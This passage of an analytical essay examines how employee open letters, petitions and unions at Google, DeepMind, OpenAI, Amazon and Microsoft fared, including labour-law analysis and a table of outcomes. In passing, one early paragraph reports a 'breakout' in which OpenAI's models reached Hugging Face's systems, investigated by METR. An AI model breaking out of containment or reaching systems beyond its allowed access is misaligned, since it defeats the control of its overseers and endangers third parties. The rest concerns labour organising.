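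A similar question arose when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026, though not for signing a letter. They wrote their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the following week. By their count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* that summer, but neither they nor OpenAI have connected the dismissals to it.

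OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details.

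Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was his communication with METR, an outside organisation investigating the breakout in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems. He had been the technical contact for that investigation. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three denied leaking information to the press.

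Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, but the researchers' warning about a chilling effect doesn't depend on that evidence. If conduct that was normal a month earlier now led to dismissal, they wrote, everyone at OpenAI would be "left guessing where the line is". An employee who can't tell what her colleagues did wrong may avoid anything similar to what they did, including conversations with outside experts that her job requires. A clear rule against a narrow kind of conduct would deter fewer people. So the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would also help the company if its policies were as clear as it said.

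Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff became quieter. Punishment can also give employees a new reason to protest, as it did at Google in 2019, when they organised sit-ins against retaliation.

### What American law protects

The National Labor Relations Act clearly protects the July petition about layoffs, which is concerted activity over working conditions, but it may not protect a letter about what a customer does with a product.

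The Supreme Court has taken a fairly broad view of which causes labour law protects. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), it protected workers who wanted to distribute a newsletter about the minimum wage and a state law on unions, even though their employer controlled neither. But the Court added that some causes would be too remote from employees' interests as employees. In 1953, it had sided with a television station that dismissed technicians for handing out leaflets attacking its programmes. The technicians were in a labour dispute with the station, but the leaflets did not mention the dispute.

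In the April letter, Google employees warned of harm to the public and to the company's reputation, so it looks more like the leaflets than the newsletter. The signers could reply that classified work changed the jobs they had agreed to do. Their case would be stronger if they asked for a right to refuse such assignments, since that demand concerns what employees have to do at work. The law is unsettled on letters that combine both kinds of demand. Whistleblower laws protect certain reports of danger or wrongdoing, but signing a statement of opinion is different from making such a report.

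The Act excludes supervisors, defined as people with the authority to do things such as hire, discipline or responsibly direct other employees. The courts also exclude managers who make company policy. The Act therefore probably would not protect most of the 20 or more directors and vice presidents who signed Google's letter, whatever the letter was about. These signers are likely to be the ones executives take most seriously, but they are also among the easiest to punish lawfully.

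Legal protection for a protest depends on its form as well as its subject. In 1939, the Supreme Court allowed a company to dismiss workers who had occupied its factory, even though the company had broken labour law. Employees who join a sit-in therefore have much weaker legal protection than those who sign a letter, even if both groups are asking for better pay.

Even a protected employee has to show why the employer dismissed her. Jeffrey Hirsch, a law professor and former National Labor Relations Board lawyer, told Fortune (2019) that Google would probably have to reinstate four employees it dismissed that year, with back pay, if others had done what the company's memo described and kept their jobs. But outsiders rarely know how a company treated similar conduct by people who were not protesting. Reinstatement can also take years, and by then the letter's other potential signers have decided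 whether to take the risk.

### The British route

In Britain, employees with two years' service can generally challenge a dismissal as unfair, so an employer needs an acceptable reason to dismiss them, even over a protest unrelated to working conditions. Most American employers can dismiss staff without a reason, but not for an unlawful one. British law also gives staff a way to turn support into an obligation on the employer, and DeepMind's London employees are trying to use it.

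In May 2026, UK-based workers at Google DeepMind asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as their representatives. Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) reports that 98% of CWU members at DeepMind supported the request, though the wider staff had not voted. The workers wanted Google to restore its weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher described unionising as a way of "restoring that leverage" employees had in 2018.

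Talks on voluntary recognition failed. On 12 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot if a union has enough support. A union official said that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. If the unions win a ballot, the company must respect the result.

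This procedure avoids some of the problems of an open letter. To check a union's support, a committee official usually compares the union's list of supporters with the employer's list of staff and shows neither side the other's list. Employees can therefore prove how many of them support the union without the employer learning which ones do. In the ballot, no employee has to be the first to declare support.

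Britain has also made it harder for an employer to keep organisers away from staff. Since 30 October 2026, unions have had a legal right of access to workplaces, and employers that keep refusing face fines of up to £500,000, according to Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. Within days, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, talk to its more than 7,000 British staff in its offices and online. With that access, a union can reach people who would never have seen a letter on an internal mailing list.

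But contracts can still deter criticism. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed the April letter under her own name, later resigned over the company's military work and released her employment agreement. Steinhorn reports that it barred her for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that London staff were growing frustrated with such restrictions. After Liguori's campaign, DeepMind began looking at changing the clause, including for people who had already signed it.

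According to the employees who spoke to Steinhorn, DeepMind's main legal argument is that a recognised union could bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company accepts or which technologies its staff work on. If that argument succeeds, the staff could win the ballot and still have no legal right to bargain over the military work that led them to organise.

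## When letters changed the employer's decision

In 2018, Google agreed to leave Project Maven about two months after the press reported its employees' letter. In 2026, it signed a contract for classified work within hours of another letter becoming public. The two disputes differ in too many ways to tell which differences mattered. Adding other letters by employees at Google, Microsoft and Amazon brings the total to 14 cases, which is enough to test some simple explanations but not to prove any of them.

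### Degrees of success

Employers rarely do everything a letter asks. A demand is *met* if the employer does the main thing the signers wanted, and *partly met* if it does some of it. The employer may also *delay* a decision, or *adopt a policy* that applies to later ones. If it does none of these, the result is *no change*. One letter can have several results. For example, Google partly met the demand to drop Maven and also adopted a policy on weapons.

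A gain may not last, as when Google removed its weapons pledge after less than seven years. A delay can also become more permanent, as a one-year pause at Amazon later did.

An employer that does what a letter asks might have done so anyway. Suppose a company is already 80% likely to drop a contract, and a letter raises the chance to 90%. If the company drops the contract, the signers will probably claim a victory, but the letter added only 10 percentage points. At another company, a letter raises the chance from 5% to 40%. That letter had more influence than the first, even if the company keeps the contract. Nobody can observe these probabilities, so any judgement about what would have happened without the letter depends on what other reasons the employer had to make the same decision.

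### More letters from 2018 and 2019

In August 2018, Google employees learned from the press about Dragonfly, the company's planned search engine for China. About 1,400 of them, or 1.6% of Alphabet's workforce, signed an internal letter asking for a role in ethical reviews and enough information to judge their own work. They wanted a lasting procedure because opposing one project at a time was, in the words of an email that Belfield quotes, "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November, more than 700 employees publicly asked Google to cancel Dragonfly.

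A Google executive told the US Senate in July 2019 that the company had ended Dragonfly. The employees' letters were only one of several causes. Human rights groups and Vice President Mike Pence had also opposed the project, and The Intercept reported that objections from Google's privacy staff had cut it off from an important source of data. Ordinary employees did not get the role in ethical reviews that they had asked for.

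Microsoft's employees had less success. In June 2018, during public anger over the separation of migrant families at the US border, hundreds of them asked the company to stop working with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Chief executive Satya Nadella replied that the work involved email, calendars and documents, not separating families, and Microsoft kept the contract.

In February 2019, more than 50 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headsets for the US Army. They also wanted a public promise not to build weapons and an outside ethics board to enforce it. Chief executive Satya Nadella refused, arguing that Microsoft should not withhold technology from the institutions that protect a democracy. The Army gave the company a much larger headset contract in 2021.

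At Amazon, 500 employees signed a letter in June 2018 asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police and to stop providing infrastructure to Palantir and other partners that helped ICE. Amazon paused police use of its face-recognition software for a year in June 2020 and extended the ban indefinitely in May 2021. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, count this as a successful campaign, but their timeline includes other events that could also have influenced Amazon. Researchers found that commercial systems performed worst on women and people with dark skin, a coalition of civil rights groups lobbied Amazon, and millions of people protested after a police officer murdered George Floyd. IBM left the market shortly before Amazon announced its pause. Amazon did not meet the demand about Palantir.

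In April 2019, Amazon employees published a letter asking for a company-wide climate plan and an end to special services for oil and gas companies. About 8,700 employees, or 1.3% of the workforce, eventually signed it. Shareholders voted down a similar proposal in May. On 19 September, the day before a planned employee walkout, Amazon promised to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040, but it did not stop working with oil companies. Amazon had already announced a narrower goal for its deliveries in February, so it would probably have adopted some climate targets without the letter, though perhaps later or weaker ones.

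### Three recent letters about AI at work and in schools

Amazon employees published another letter in November 2025. They asked for renewable power for all data centres, a say for employees in how Amazon uses AI, and a promise not to supply AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. More than 1,000 had signed by early December (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI*), and the count later reached 1,235. Amazon called the claim that it had abandoned its climate commitments "categorically false" and made no concessions.

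The signers made up 0.08% of Amazon's 1.53 million employees. They would be about 0.35% of its 350,000 corporate staff, but that figure overstates participation because the signers included warehouse workers and Whole Foods cashiers. The 2019 climate letter got seven times as many signatures from a workforce less than half the size. Signers of the later letter gave job titles rather than names. They had reason to be careful because Amazon had dismissed two leaders of the climate campaign in 2020. The company cited policy violations and later settled a labour complaint over the dismissals.

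In November 2026, a group calling itself "concerned Microsoft workers" circulated a letter against the company's AI policy, which it called "speed-at-all-costs" (Kerr, 2026, *Joyless and demoralizing*). According to Kanchwala, in *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'*, the group wanted employees to help decide how the company builds and uses AI, and wanted managers to stop rewarding or reprimanding people for how much they used it. Vendors, interns and contractors could join as well as employees. The group published no signature count, so colleagues could not tell how much support it had. CEO Satya Nadella showed no sign of easing the pressure to use AI. In early December, he said that not every team had "got the memo" on AI (Arshad, 2026, *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*).

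Also in November 2026, Google announced that it would switch off its Gemini AI tools and Search for school accounts unless schools turned them on. Schools that wanted Search would have to accept its built-in AI features. More than 540 employees and contractors signed a union petition asking Google to let schools have Search without AI (Constantin, 2026, *Google staff push back on cutting off Search for schools*). They warned that the policy could drive schools away from Google products altogether. The union also argued that lost business could threaten jobs (Yildirim, 2026, *Google Employees Petition to Let Schools Use Search Without AI*).

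By 1 December, Google had not announced a reversal. Los Angeles schools had reportedly used another company's app to block the AI summaries (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*).

### The letters side by side

The table uses the total workforce for participation rates unless it says otherwise. A dash means there was no gain to assess.

| Letter | Main demand | Signatures | Participation rate | Result | Did the gain last? | Likely without the letter? |
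|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven (2018) | Cancel the contract and ban warfare technology | Nearly 5,000 | 5.9% | Partly met; policy adopted | Weapons pledge removed in 2025 | Probably not |
| Microsoft, immigration enforcement (2018) | End work with ICE | Hundreds | Under 1% | No change | – | – |
| Amazon, face recognition (2018) | Stop sales to police and support for Palantir | 500 | 0.1% | Partly met after two years | Pause became indefinite in 2021 | Probably |
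| Google, Dragonfly (2018) | Give staff a role in ethical reviews; later, cancel the project | About 1,400; later over 700 | 1.6%; later 0.7% | Project cancelled; no staff role in reviews | Yes | Possibly |
| Microsoft, army headsets (2019) | Cancel the contract and stop weapons work | More than 50 at first | 0.04% | No change | – | – |
| Amazon, climate (2019) | Adopt a climate plan and end oil and gas services | About 8,700 | 1.3% | Partly met; policy adopted | Target remains, but emissions have risen | In part |
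| OpenAI, Altman (2023) | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | 747 | 97% | Mostly met | Yes | Probably, but later |
| Right to warn (2024) | Protect employees who raise AI risks | 13 | Unknown | Partly met, mostly beforehand | Mostly | Mostly |
| Amazon, AI (2025) | Clean power, a say for staff and limits on use | 1,235 | 0.08% | No change | – | – |
| Google and OpenAI, military AI (February 2026) | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | Nearly 1,000 | About 0.5% of both workforces | No joint refusal; OpenAI later renegotiated | – | – |
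| Google, classified work (April 2026) | Refuse the contract | About 1,000 | 0.5% | No change | – | – |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | US government support for tools to slow AI | 1,324 | 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI on the first day | No change in government policy | – | – |
| Microsoft, AI mandates (November 2026) | Give staff a say and stop tying AI use to rewards | Not published | Unknown | No change by early December | – | – |
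| Google, school search (November 2026) | Let schools have Search without AI | More than 540 | 0.3% | No change by 1 December | – | – |

### Participation

Eleven of the letters made demands of employers and have at least approximate participation rates. Four had rates above 1%, and in all four cases the employer met at least part of the demands. Of the other seven, only Amazon's face-recognition letter was followed by a concession.

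If the five successes were spread randomly among the eleven letters, the four with the highest participation would all succeed only about once in 66 tries. But this overstates the evidence, because the 1% threshold was chosen after seeing the results. Three of those four letters also date from 2018 and 2019, before Google became more willing to resist protest. And if executives find a project hard to defend, many employees probably dislike it too, so the letter might attract many signatures and the employer might make a concession without one causing the other.

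OpenAI is the clearest example of high participation helping. Amazon's face-recognition letter doesn't fit this pattern, since only one employee in a thousand signed it. These letters don't show whether support from, say, 30% of employees makes much difference, because no letter to an employer in the table was signed by between 6% and 97% of employees.

### Scarce skills and other jobs

Belfield uses a definition from labour economics, in which bargaining power is the ability to impose costs on the other side if there is no agreement and to avoid or absorb one's own costs. Employees who are hard to replace can impose a larger cost, and those with job offers elsewhere lose less by leaving.

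OpenAI's staff were hard to replace and had jointly threatened to leave. The DeepMind researchers who signed Google's April 2026 letter were also hard to replace, but they had not jointly threatened to leave, and Google signed the contract despite the letter. Scarce skills give employees little leverage if managers expect them to keep working whatever happens.

Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. This is evidence that AI workers do leave over such concerns. However, estimates of the number of people with AI skills at the time ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, so nobody could say precisely how scarce they were.

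Employee letters can work even when the signers have no outside job offer. Amazon adopted a climate policy after its employees' climate letter, though no competitor had offered to hire the signers as a group. A public campaign can embarrass a company even if its employees intend to stay.

Employees who could find work elsewhere may still gain little leverage by threatening to resign if their employer is already paying people to leave. When the Microsoft letter attracted attention, the company had just offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 employees, 27% of its workforce. Microsoft might still have worried that the buyouts would tempt people it wanted to keep, but the letter was anonymous, so Microsoft couldn't tell from it who those people were.

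### Cost and timing of a concession

Companies can most easily agree to refuse work when they have no existing contract to lose. After the 2016 US election, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build databases that would target people by religion or national origin. Boag and colleagues list ten companies, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, that made similar commitments, and they treat the campaign as a success because the Trump administration did not create a Muslim registry. But none of the companies gave up an existing contract, and it is unclear whether their refusals affected the government's decision.

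Even a small contract can be hard to end. Microsoft's contract with ICE was worth a reported $19.4 million, a trivial amount for the company, but ending it could have made other government customers wonder whether employees could stop their projects too. Google's school petition raises a similar problem. The AI features disappeared from Search in Los Angeles schools over one weekend, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026). Hiding them appears technically easy, but Google has promoted the combination of AI and Search for months and may not want to help customers separate them.

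Abdalla thinks worker activism has become less effective partly because companies now accept contract terms that stop them from cancelling under pressure from staff. A company that breaks such a contract may have to pay, whereas Google could let the Maven contract expire.

A deadline helps if the employer must make a decision by then and would prefer to settle the dispute first. Amazon's announcement the day before the climate walkout fits this explanation, though the company may have been planning it for months. The Pentagon's February 2026 deadline helped Google and OpenAI employees gather signatures quickly, but it does not fit because the Pentagon controlled it and OpenAI used the moment to make a deal. Google's school policy takes effect early in 2027, so the petition's signers still have time to influence it.

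Belfield's account of "veto players" suggests why timing might matter. In political science, a veto player is someone whose agreement is needed to change the existing situation. Belfield argues that AI employees could act as veto players when managers and governments wanted to begin military work. Once the work is under way, keeping the contract is the default, so employees who object need others to agree to a change.

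Google's cancellation of Dragonfly before launch and Microsoft's refusal to end its army contract both fit this pattern. The April 2026 letter from Google employees does not, since it appeared before the company signed the new agreement. Employees can veto a project only if the company can't do it without them, and signing a letter doesn't by itself show that the company needs them.

### Divided managers and outside allies

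Ilya Sutskever's change of sides at OpenAI is the clearest case of divided leadership helping a letter succeed. At Google, support from some senior staff did not stop the classified contract in April 2026. Disagreement among managers matters more when the dissenters can delay a decision or withhold something the project needs, as the privacy staff apparently did with Dragonfly.

Outside allies can keep pressing a company after its employees have run out of options. Amazon paused sales of face recognition to police two years after its employees' letter became public. Civil rights groups and researchers had kept arguing against the sales, and the protests of 2020 made the issue urgent. But the outcry over family separation did not make Microsoft drop ICE as a customer, and the company still had contracts with the agency when its employees complained again in 2026.

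Some allies have more influence because they are customers. Belfield expected companies that sell to the public, such as Google, to be more sensitive to public opinion than those that rely on large clients, such as Palantir. Google's school petition is a slightly different case, because schools are large clients that can take their business elsewhere. Yildirim reports that New York City, Los Angeles and Chicago were considering other search engines. Constantin notes that Google's Chrome operating system ran on 58% of the laptops and tablets shipped to US schools in 2025, so Google has a large market to protect. If Google gives way, the districts' threat to switch will probably explain more of the decision than the 540 signatures.

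### What the archives miss

Researchers have collected many more cases than the table includes. The Collective Action in Tech archive, which Tarnoff and the researcher JS Tan help maintain, had about 500 entries when Boag and colleagues studied it. Its creators, including Tan and Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya, searched news databases for employment terms appearing near words such as "petition", "strike" and "open letter". The archive covers workers ranging from engineers to gig workers. In their work on AI, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan count as AI workers all people whose employers produce or use AI systems, a much broader group than the specialists Belfield focuses on.

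The archive still has 1.7 entries about white-collar workers for every one about blue-collar workers. Boag and colleagues found an "ethics" label on 49.8% of the white-collar entries and 8.6% of the blue-collar ones. A comparison based on the archive could therefore make ethical protest look more typical of technology workers than it is. The archive's creators also relied mainly on English-language news, so they probably missed many disputes elsewhere.

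Boag and colleagues criticise Belfield for using a handful of famous cases without convincingly explaining why some campaigns succeed and others fail. But their own three detailed cases were all successes, so they cannot show whether failed campaigns had the same features. Abdalla's newspaper search was more systematic, starting with 11,859 articles. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Employees may have protested less, perhaps because of retaliation, or newspapers may have covered protests less.

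Abdalla also asked current and former employees with experience of activism to compare the likely impact of different actions. Rankings based on two random halves of their answers had a correlation of 0.92, so the activists largely agreed about which actions work, but they could all have been mistaken.

News coverage can make letters seem more or less successful than they are. Suppose employees write 100 letters and 20 succeed. If reporters hear about 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, the public record will contain 16 of each, and letters will appear to work half the time. Coverage can also miss successes, because an employer may quietly drop a plan after managers see a draft, in which case nobody publishes the letter or records a success.

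The effects of the seven conditions would be hard to separate even with a complete record of famous letters. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and 14 letters can cover at most 14 of them. At OpenAI, high participation, scarce skills, job offers, a divided board and powerful allies were all present, so the letter's success doesn't show which of them the signers needed.

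Recent letters have also had less time to work. Amazon took about five months to announce its climate pledge, Google took eleven months to confirm the end of Dragonfly, and Amazon took two years to restrict face recognition. Google's school petition was less than two weeks old on 1 December, and OpenAI's letter was the only one in the table that had clearly succeeded that quickly.
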